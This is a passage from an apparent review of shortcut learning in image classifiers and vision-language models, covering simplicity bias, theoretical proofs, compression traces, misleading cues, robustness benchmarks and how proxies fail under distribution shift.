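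Researchers have several explanations for the preference. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) recounts a proof for a one-layer network in which the adjustments for a simple feature keep pushing in one direction, while those for a complex feature fluctuate. It also describes the volume hypothesis, which holds that the weight settings that produce simple solutions fill a region orders of magnitude larger than those that produce complex ones. Even an optimiser that does not use gradients would therefore be likely to find a simple solution. Networks seem to favour simple functions even before training, according to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), which also cites work linking this tendency to their success on new data. The bias that leads a network to a blue line may therefore also stop it from merely memorising its training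 images.

*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, suggests that networks may favour patterns for being common rather than simple, and that common patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, tend to be simple. The seven-stretch experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the value 0.0001 appears in about four-sevenths of the examples that contain the proxy, whereas each stretch of *x*₁ accounts for only one-seventh.

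The preference also depends on the optimiser. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns stronger patterns before weaker ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of a newer optimiser called Muon, learns them all at the same time and so lacks this form of simplicity bias. That may not make it safer. The paper cites a suggestion that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features.

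### A proof for the XOR problem

Experiments like these leave open whether the networks would have found the right rule with different settings or more training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved for one problem that the network learns the shortcut first, and that the shortcut still dominates by the time the network would otherwise have learned the right rule.

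Each input in their problem is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal (the exclusive-or function, or XOR). Neither number gives any information about the label by itself, so a network has to combine them. The third number, the proxy, equals the label in all but a small share *λ* of the examples. The remaining numbers are random.

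The network has one hidden layer and learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each batch of examples. Earlier work established roughly how many steps such a network needs to learn XOR without a proxy. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed the network after about that many steps with the proxy present. They proved that as *d* grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the proxy agrees with the label and zero on examples where it does not.

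In the proof, the weights for the proxy and for XOR both grow exponentially at first, but the proxy has a head start that increases with the square root of *d*. Most examples push the weight on the third number the same way, whereas the pushes on the first two largely cancel until the network has begun to combine them. Soon the proxy alone determines the answer. In the longer phase that follows, the network is confident and correct on most examples, so these examples, which could also have taught it XOR, cause hardly any further adjustment. The network still gets the exceptions wrong, but they are too rare to make up for this.

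This result requires small starting weights, very large batches and a low learning rate. The most restrictive condition is that *λ* shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as *d* increases, so the proxy has to be nearly perfect. But each batch contains far more than *d* examples, so training can include a very large number of exceptions and still fail to teach the network XOR in the time allowed.

The result changes when the share of exceptions stays fixed. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with *d* = 100, networks with a large enough share did eventually learn XOR and classified both groups correctly. They did not forget the proxy, and some neurons specialised in it while others specialised in XOR. For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated how fast the XOR feature grows once the proxy has stopped growing:

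*R*(*λ*) = 2*λ*(1 − *λ*) ln((1 − *λ*)/*λ*).

This rate is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. The time XOR needs to overtake the proxy is inversely proportional to the rate, apart from a factor that changes slowly. Reducing the exceptions from 10% to 0.1% therefore makes XOR take at least about thirty times as long to overtake the proxy. Thesing and colleagues studied the case with no exceptions, where the rate is zero.

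In Li and colleagues' theory, training on the whole data set at once favours the shortcut, whereas training on small random batches favours the core feature. They assume that the network already contains separate parts for the two. Their result looks like the opposite of LaBonte and Muthukumar's, but the two do not conflict, because LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof needs batches so large that little randomness remains. When Thesing and colleagues had only seven or sixty examples, they trained on all of them at once, and Li and colleagues would expect a shortcut in that case. However, the network that Thesing and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples learned the proxy from batches of 50. Small batches may help when some examples contradict the proxy, but they cannot add such examples to data that has none.

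### How much evidence it takes

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate how much data will move a network from one rule to another. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For a rule that takes *L* bits to state, and *N* examples, the total length is

*L* + *N* × *D*,

where *D* is the average number of extra bits per example needed to make up for the rule's imperfect predictions. (The full formula has another term, which is the same for every rule and so does not affect the choice.) A simple proxy has a small *L* but may have a large *D*. The intended rule becomes the cheaper one when *N* exceeds

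(*L*_intended − *L*_proxy) / (*D*_proxy − *D*_intended).

For example, suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to state than the proxy but saves a tenth of a bit per example. The savings outweigh the extra length after 10,000 examples. If the proxy rarely fails, so that the intended rule saves only a thousandth of a bit per example, this takes a million examples. If the proxy never fails, the intended rule saves nothing, and no number of examples is enough. On this account, Thesing and colleagues were right that more data of the same kind would not have helped, even though they had too few runs to show it.

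Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to classify images of coloured digits as below or above 5. They varied how reliable the colour was as a cue and used data sets of many sizes. The sizes at which the networks switched from one feature to another closely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses different features, which is often untrue of real images.

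The same theory predicts that too much data can lead a network to a false rule. Marty and colleagues added small watermarks to some of the images. These revealed more about the label than the digit did, but came in so many patterns that a network needed many examples to learn them. The networks relied mainly on the shape of the digit when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when they had more, even though the false rule was more complex than the intended one. This is evidence against the claim that training always favours the simpler rule.

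How often real data contain a perfect or nearly perfect proxy therefore matters. Such proxies are less artificial than they appear in the experiments. For example, scanner traces may separate the classes completely if every cancer image comes from one clinic and every healthy image from another. Collecting ten times as many images split the same way would leave *D*_proxy at zero, but adding a few hundred cancer images from the clinic that had supplied only healthy ones would make it nonzero.

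### When no network of a given size is stable

The theorem by Bastounis and colleagues describes problems in which no network of the chosen size can follow the intended rule, so a network can be accurate only by using the proxy. In the experiments, by contrast, a network was able to follow the intended rule but learned another.

It applies to networks built from ReLUs, the common units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. There are infinitely many classification functions *f* for which the following is true. For any *ε* > 0, however small, there are infinitely many probability distributions from which one can draw the data. Choose any sizes *N*₁, …, *N*_{*L*−1} for the hidden layers, any whole number *q* and any probability *p* between 0 and 1. Then draw *r* training examples and *s* test examples, with

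*r* + *s* ≥ *C* × max{*p*⁻³, [*q*(*N*₁ + 1)⋯(*N*_{*L*−1} + 1)]^{3/2}},

where *C* is a constant. With probability greater than 1 − *p*:

- some network of the chosen size has the lowest possible training error and labels every training and test example correctly;
- for every network of that size, some change smaller than *ε*, to at most two of the input numbers, makes it mislabel at least *q* of the examples, and the same change works for all of them;
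- a network of another size labels every example correctly and keeps doing so under small enough changes.

The proof uses almost the same function as the seven-stretch experiment. The label again depends on whether ⌈*a*/*x*₁⌉ is odd or even, but *x*₁ can now come arbitrarily close to zero, where the label switches infinitely often. The examples lie on a sequence of points approaching zero. The second input, *x*₂, is again the proxy. It equals *δ*, a number smaller than *ε*, when the label is 1, and 0 otherwise. The argument has four steps.

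1. A network of any size can label all the examples correctly by reading *x*₂ and multiplying it by 1/*δ*.
2. A change of *δ* in *x*₂ erases the proxy, and the network then has only *x*₁ to go on.
3. As *x*₁ varies, the output of a ReLU network is made up of straight pieces, at most (*N*₁ + 1)⋯(*N*_{*L*−1} + 1) of them. On each piece it can change from one label to the other only once. With enough data, the labels switch more often than the network has pieces, so it must get some examples wrong.
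4. A larger network has enough pieces to follow *x*₁ alone, and can ignore *x*₂.

The third step does not depend on how the network is trained, so no training method can avoid the problem. Bastounis and colleagues point out that this includes adversarial training, in which developers train a network on deliberately altered examples. For these problems, adversarial training can make a network of fixed size more stable only by making it less accurate. More data can make the problem worse by adding more switches. The only solution is to let the network grow with the data.

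By contrast, the seven-stretch experiment required only six switches from a network with up to 105 pieces, so the third step does not apply. The theorem supports the parts of the conjecture about success and instability by showing that accuracy can come entirely from an unstable proxy. It is not evidence that training favours simple rules, because these networks have no stable alternative.

It is doubtful that this result tells us much about photographs. The correct label for a picture does not switch repeatedly between "fire truck" and something else as some quantity in the image gradually falls. The theorem also requires a huge amount of data relative to the size of the network. For a single hidden layer of 104 units, the constant in the proof means that more than four billion examples are needed. A network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units each would need more than 10⁴⁵ examples even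 if the constant were 1. No image collection has close to that many, so the theorem does not apply to the networks people use, though they may still be unstable for other reasons.

The stable network in the third bullet point is also only very weakly stable. The theorem guarantees that its answers stay the same under changes smaller than (*Cn*)⁻⁴, where *n* is the size of the larger data set divided by *p*. With 104 hidden units and the smallest permitted amount of data, that limit is less than 10⁻⁶⁰. An ordinary digital photograph records 256 levels of brightness for each colour, so a guarantee this small would be useless for images. The intended rule is just as sensitive to small changes near zero, where its switches are very close together, and in this respect the problem is unlike recognising a truck.

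Even so, the theorem shows that a network can be unstable when it makes no mistakes on a very large test set and a stable, accurate network exists for its task. Bastounis and colleagues describe only a few strange problems where this happens, but they are enough to refute a general argument that these two facts guarantee stability. The seven-stretch experiment is another counterexample, and its network was large enough to follow the intended rule. To use the argument for a particular classifier, an engineer would have to know something about its task and data, such as whether the training images contain a faint cue that matches the labels. Checking directly whether a finished network is stable is a separate problem with its own limits.

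## What current image classifiers rely on

Thesing and colleagues ran experiments on artificial data. Researchers have since studied networks trained on millions of photographs, by removing one kind of cue at a time or by making a familiar cue point to the wrong answer. These networks use many of the cues people use, but also cues that people ignore or can't see.

### Texture or parts of objects

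In 2019, the best-known answer to what image classifiers rely on was texture. That year, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published tests using pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. People mostly named the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture. This seemed to fit the conjecture well, because texture often goes with the right label but people make little use of it.

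Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test was biased. The textures included colour and fragments of outline. They also filled the background, so each picture contained more evidence for the texture than for the shape. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. A forced choice between two cues may also show only which one is more prominent, not how much a network needs either of them to label an ordinary photograph.

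Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They tested 12 networks and 20 people on 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories, showing the people each picture for a fifth of a second. They smoothed away texture with a filter that kept most edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into squares and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid broke up the object's overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also broke up many of its parts.

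| Share of original accuracy kept | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
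| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

With basic training, ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network, kept most of its accuracy without texture, so texture cannot have been its main cue. It did much worse when the squares shrank from about 75 pixels across in the coarse grid to 37 in the fine one, in pictures 224 pixels wide. The network seems to have needed intact parts of roughly that size, which in many photographs might be a wheel or a dog's muzzle. People use such parts too, but they do much better than the network when the parts are broken up.

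Modern training more than doubled the share that the same network kept, so its weakness was not built into the design. A newer network design, ConvNeXtV2, did slightly better. CLIP, a vision encoder trained to match pictures with their captions, came closest to people. But some networks still in use, such as the small MobileNetV3, were as fragile as the old ResNet50.

These figures probably make the newer networks look slightly better than they are. Burgert and colleagues point out that some modern training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble the shuffling, such as blanking out patches, so those networks may already have been trained on similar changes. Similar scores also don't prove that two systems use the same cues. CLIP and people lost about the same share of their accuracy, but they may have failed on different pictures.

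What a classifier relies on also depends on the kind of images it is trained on. ResNet50 relied more on colour when Burgert and colleagues trained it on medical images, and more on texture when they trained it on images of the ground taken from above. Both seem reasonable, since colour matters in stained tissue and a field seen from the air is largely texture. In images taken from above, texture may be part of the original structure.

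### Traces of the camera and the file

All the cues in those tests are visible. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) studied traces that people can rarely see, left in the pixels by JPEG compression, resizing, sharpening and camera settings. It used measures from *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025), which found that such traces affect the output of widely used vision encoders.

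To test whether an encoder registers a trace such as compression level, researchers train a simple classifier to predict it from the encoder's features alone. If the classifier does better than chance, the features contain the trace. The researchers then measure how much the trace interferes with recognition. They give each test photograph the label of the labelled photographs whose features are most similar to its own. In one run, the photographs of the correct class share the test photograph's compression level and all the others have a different one. In another run, only the photographs of other classes share it. An encoder that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both runs, so the gap in accuracy indicates how much compression interferes with recognition. A similar test compares pictures of the same subject from smartphones and digital cameras.

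Stojnić and colleagues suspected that encoders learn these traces because they are associated with the labels in the training data. They measured the association with Cramér's *V*, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when the association is perfect. The value for compression settings and labels was low in both versions of ImageNet, at 0.047 in the standard thousand-class version and 0.067 in a larger one. Still, for all four network designs they compared, the encoder trained on the larger version registered the traces more strongly, and the traces interfered more with its results. This is only suggestive, because the two versions also differ in other ways.

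They therefore created the link themselves. They recompressed all of ImageNet with 22 different settings and randomly assigned one setting to each class. A chosen share of the images got the setting assigned to their class, and the rest got a random one. They then trained a ResNet50 on each version of the data.

With no link, the network's features contained almost no information about compression. They contained more after training on ordinary ImageNet, which is good evidence that the weak link naturally present in ImageNet is enough for a network to learn. The stronger the link, the more information about compression the features contained and the more it distracted the network. Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed while the link was weak, but fell increasingly steeply as the link became strong. Accuracy rose on test images recompressed in the same way as the training images.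 A developer who tested only on images from the same source as the training images would therefore have seen the score improve as the network became worse at recognising objects.

The compression trace could narrow down the options, but the network still needed something else in the picture to choose among them. With 22 compression settings for a thousand classes, about 45 classes share each setting, so even with a perfect link between class and setting, someone who knew only the setting could guess the class about 2% of the time.

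Stojnić and colleagues found the same pattern with two other network designs, and with resizing instead of compression. Networks that had learned to use compression also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, so they had apparently learned to use fine pixel detail in general. The early layers of an ordinary ResNet50 detect compression too, but its deeper layers partly discard that information, while the deeper layers of the network trained with a strong link keep it.

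Camera settings also correlate with subject matter in web images. Stojnić and colleagues sorted about 40 million captioned photographs from LAION, a huge collection of web images, into 6,238 topics. Football pictures, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They drew three sets of 6.4 million images and trained encoders on each set to match pictures with captions. One set kept the natural link between topic and camera settings (*V* = 0.255), one was chosen to weaken it (0.166), and one was chosen to strengthen it (0.396). These values are not comparable with those for ImageNet, which concern compression. Camera type interfered most with the encoder trained on the set with the strongest link, which was also the worst at recognising objects. The weakest link generally had the opposite effect.

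Stojnić and colleagues also tried two remedies on a ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. In the first, they blurred some training images and changed or removed their colours, which makes the traces less reliable. In the second, they added a layer to the finished network and trained it to alter the features until a second classifier could no longer identify the compression from them.

| Version of ResNet50 | Accuracy | Distraction by compression | Distraction by resizing | Distraction by camera type |
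|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.2% | 2.7 points | 4.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Blur and colour changes | 77.3% | 1.4 points | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Added layer | 77.2% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 points | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |

The added layer was trained only against compression but also reduced the other two distractions. Together, the two remedies lowered this network's accuracy by 1.7 points. On several large pretrained encoders, the added layer left accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly. Some traces remained with both remedies, since a classifier could still pick the right one of six compression levels 24.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% by guessing.

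Training with blur and colour changes also improved the ResNet50's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. Its accuracy on sketches, for example, rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. Less reliance on traces may be part of the reason, but training on greyscale pictures would probably help with sketches anyway.

The top row of the table matters most for the conjecture. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50 changed by only three or four points, even when Stojnić and colleagues arranged the traces to help or hinder recognition as much as possible. Its answers therefore depend mostly on other things. The danger is greater when a trace is strongly correlated with the label.

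Developers can't avoid these traces by training on artificial images. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression settings. The network was about as sensitive to the traces as one trained on photographs. They suggest that the generator reproduces the traces in its training data.

Training without labels does not solve the problem either. Encoders in the DINO family learn this way, by matching different views of the same picture. Stojnić and colleagues report that these encoders are less sensitive to traces but not immune, because the views share the picture's traces. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used techniques that link a model's output to parts of its input, and reports that predictions that are right for the wrong reasons are widespread in models trained without labels. The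 formal definition of a false structure compares two ways of labelling images, so it does not cover this case. But any classifier that uses such an encoder can inherit the problem, however carefully people labelled its own training images.

### When the context points the wrong way

Many newer image classifiers are vision-language models, which are given a picture and a question and reply in words. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for accidental cues that these models still rely on despite their highly varied training data. For example, a model may say that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visible, or that a person walking with ski poles is skiing.

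The researchers started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors probably came from a misleading cue, and human reviewers accepted 194 of the errors it picked. For each accepted error, they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the cue if at least one of three models was 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures that contained it. This left 124 cues, on which they tested 15 models.

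| Model | Original misleading pictures | Generated misleading pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than guessing on the original pictures, and the best score was 37.9%. Yang and colleagues selected those pictures from GPT-4o's mistakes, many of which other models probably share, so the scores probably exaggerate the models' weakness. The generated pictures are a fairer test, and the models still did badly on them. But the ordinary questions are different and perhaps easier, so the cue may not account for the whole gap.

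The 124 patterns make up about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-4o itself did the first round of screening. The method also can't detect cases where a model relied on a cue and happened to be right. For example, a model that answers "rain" whenever an image contains an umbrella will usually be correct.

Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its score on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is about what guessing would achieve. Extra training helped more. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated pictures for some of the patterns and tested it on the others. Its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. They suggest that models depend on shortcuts for part of their normal performance. That may be right, but the model may instead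 have learned a new shortcut of avoiding obvious answers, because these were generally wrong in the extra training data.

Tests of newer models show the same weakness. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models on counting the parts of familiar things in normal pictures and in altered ones, such as an animal with an extra leg. Accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored close to 100% on both. Most of the wrong answers gave the usual number. The models detected the visual evidence but gave it too little weight, and they relied on it more when they could reason first or were given a hint that the number might be unusual. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), tools that crop or enlarge the picture helped commercial models with a similar problem, but did little for several open models and sometimes made them worse.

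Backgrounds still cause errors too. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training models, including the recent Qwen3.5-9B, to stop inferring an object from its usual surroundings. After this training, the models' outputs included fewer objects that were not in the image, which suggests that the surroundings had caused some of the earlier errors.

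### Answers without a picture

A vision-language model can also base its answer on the wording of the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about pictures without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing picture more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind testers often use, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro often reported serious conditions, such as heart attacks and skin cancer, when asked to diagnose medical images that did not exist. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore get an alarming diagnosis without ever learning that the model had received no image.

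Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would explain part of this, but not all of it. They also trained a small text-only language model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than ten points on average.

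The benchmark questions contain cues that let a model answer without seeing the picture. This makes the benchmarks poor tests of vision, but a model may still use the picture when it has one.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training does so little to prevent this. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it, by exactly

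*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

where *H* stands for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" 90% of the time, and the picture always settles it. The picture then saves about 0.47 bits per question, compared with one bit if both answers were equally common. When the wording nearly gives the answer away, the saving is close to zero, and training has almost no reason to favour a model that looks. The quantity plays the same role as the saving per example in Marty and colleagues' theory.

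Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched pictures, so nothing in the loss discourages a model from inventing one. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models, some more than once, on data that included blank and wrong pictures, with a refusal as the correct response. Before this extra training, the models answered as if they had the right picture in 45% to 88% of such cases, and afterwards in 3% to 18%. Most of the remaining failures were on wrong pictures of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The models also became more likely to refuse valid pictures. Four training runs of the same model wrongly refused between 3.5% and 25% of them, so the method is not yet very dependable.

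### Stability has improved, at a price

The usual measure of instability is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after a standard set of attacks has made tiny alterations to try to change its answer. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records it for CIFAR-10, where the attacks may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. In April 2026 the leading network had an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. A network from 2018 on the same list scored 87.14% and 44.04%, and a normally trained network scored 94.78% and 0.0%.

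Researchers have made considerable progress, but only with networks trained specifically for stability. The loss of ordinary accuracy is larger on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust ImageNet network on the leaderboard has an ordinary accuracy of 78.8% and a robust accuracy of 62.1% against changes half as large. The best ordinary network reaches an ordinary accuracy of 91.0%. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. Robust ImageNet networks scored an average of 8.5 points lower than normal ones of the same design. None of the robust networks on the leaderboard is newer than 2024, so the figures may understate what is now possible.

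If networks are unstable because they use the wrong features, stable networks might use the right ones. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that each made two of the networks favour different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels.

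On pictures designed to make two networks give opposite answers, each network agreed with people about half the time. This is limited evidence of how well the networks match people, because a person had to choose one of the two answers, so the average had to be 50%. A better test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were unusually hard. Still, a network can be fairly stable and divide categories differently from people.

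### How much of the conjecture stands

Image classifiers gain some accuracy from cues that people would not use, but weakening the traces invisible to people lowered a ResNet50's accuracy by less than two points. Much of that model's accuracy probably comes from parts of objects that people would recognise. Vision-language models can gain far more from the wording of a question, at least on public benchmarks.

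Ordinary training still produces very unstable networks, as Thesing and colleagues said, but their explanation is weaker now than in 2019. Reznik and colleagues' networks are relatively stable but still differ from people. Making a network stable and getting it to use the right features seem to be at least partly separate problems.

There is less evidence about simplicity. Networks detect compression in their early layers, which suggests that it is easy to learn, and they use it more as it becomes more reliable. But none of these studies measured how complex a network's whole rule was, or compared it with the rule that people use. The claim that training "forces" a network to learn a false structure is the hardest to defend, because what a network relies on depends a good deal on how its developers train it. Burgert and colleagues' ResNet50, for example, relied much less on intact parts of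 objects after modern training.

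## How a proxy fails when conditions change

A classifier that relies on a proxy is right exactly as often as the proxy agrees with the label. That agreement may not hold for images collected at another place or time. For example, if a clinic that used to place a ruler only beside worrying moles starts measuring every mole, a network that relies on rulers will raise false alarms, even though the network itself has not changed.

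### Four ways a proxy can fail

Take an archive of 20,000 images, of which 1,000 (5%) show a disease. A share *a* of the diseased images and a share *b* of the healthy ones carry a marker. For the rule "diseased if there is a marker",

- sensitivity = *a*;
- specificity = 1 − *b*;
- accuracy = 0.05*a* + 0.95(1 − *b*).

With *a* = 95% and *b* = 5%, all three equal 95%. Now a second hospital, where the disease is just as common, starts to use the classifier. Its markers could differ in four ways:

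- The marker vanishes, because nobody there uses one (*a* = *b* = 0).
- It loses its link to the label. Staff use as many markers as before, but for a purpose unrelated to the disease (*a* = *b* = 9.5%).
- It reverses, because staff mark the images they have already checked and found healthy (*a* = 5%, *b* = 95%).
- It appears without the object. Staff still mark the diseased images, but for some other reason they also mark half of the healthy ones (*a* = 95%, *b* = 50%).

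| Marker | Diseased patients found, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 19,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the archive | 950 | 950 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Vanishes | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Loses its link | 95 | 1,805 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 86.5% |
| Reverses | 50 | 18,050 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Appears without the object | 950 | 9,500 | 95% | 50% | 52.3% |

If the marker vanishes, the classifier misses every patient with the disease, yet its accuracy stays at 95%, because it loses 950 correct detections but also avoids 950 false alarms. If the disease were rarer, accuracy would rise. If the marker is no longer linked to the disease, the classifier still flags 1,900 people, as many as before, so counting alarms would not reveal the problem. If the link reverses, the problem is much easier to spot, because the classifier would flag nine people in ten.

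The proxy can also appear in an image that belongs to none of the classes. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the example of foxes that usually appear in autumn scenes and wolves that usually appear in snow. A network that learned to identify the animals by these surroundings might classify any picture of autumn leaves as a fox.

Most networks combine a proxy with better cues, so they fail less completely than the marker rule. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test. The classifier's accuracy was close to 99% in training and 14% in the test, while a rule that used only shape scored about 85% in both. A rule that used only colour would have scored 2% in the test, so the classifier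 must have used shape to some extent, but it relied far more on colour.

### Why such failures are hard to notice

A hospital would catch few proxy failures by having a doctor check every image the classifier labels with low confidence, because the proxy also produces the confidence. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) proves, for a simple mathematical model, that an input with the right background and no object can receive any level of confidence short of 100%. The required background strength grows only with the logarithm of the odds, so for two equally common classes, 99.9% confidence takes a background only about three times as strong as 90% confidence does.

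Confident errors also occur on real photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, very few of the men are blond. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained to recognise blond hair often label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports that an ordinary classifier averaged 92.4% accuracy on this task, but only 50.5% on the worst group. The gap was wider on Waterbirds, a set of partly artificial pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Accuracy there was 88.8% on average and 32.2% on the worst group. An average can hide a gap of this size because the groups on which the proxy fails are usually small.

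The errors are also correlated. If a hospital replaces its scanner, every image from the new machine lacks the traces of the old one, and every other hospital that buys the same scanner and classifier has the same problem on the same kind of patient. A second opinion from a copy of the network won't catch these errors, because the copy makes them too. If two readers each miss 5% of cases independently, both will miss the same case only 0.25% of the time, but this can rise to the full 5% if they depend on the same proxy.

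### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two networks with the same test score may fail in different ways. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. They contrast this with a structural failure, in which the proxy holds information that the rest of the image lacks, for instance because a doctor added a mark after examining the patient. A network then needs the proxy to get the best possible test score, so all well-trained networks should share the defect. If the rest of the image is enough to determine the label, a network could score just as well without the proxy, and whether it uses the proxy may depend on chance.

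D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets, for example, the starting weights. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network with much more pretraining, varying only the random choices in the final training stage. They tested every model on ordinary ImageNet photographs, corrupted copies of those photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

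| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on any of the corruptions. Still, all the networks did worse on pixelated images, and this drop was far larger than the differences between them. Even the best of the 50 got most pixelated images wrong. The networks differed more in how they labeled individual images than in overall accuracy. On average, two ResNet-50s gave different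 labels to 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in a medical system. They made ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on 287 photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Performance varied more between versions on these photographs than on the ordinary test set. Two of the versions gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one, so a manufacturer could not have used the ordinary test to decide which of them to sell.

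### Accuracy on the line

A high test score is often an excellent guide to performance elsewhere, which one might not expect if networks often relied on fragile proxies. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and compared their accuracy on familiar and new data. They rescaled both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and found that the points for different models often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models for ImageNet and a later test set collected in the same way, and for 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Nearly all the models did worse on the new data, but by a predictable amount, and the models that did best on the familiar data generally did best on the new data too.

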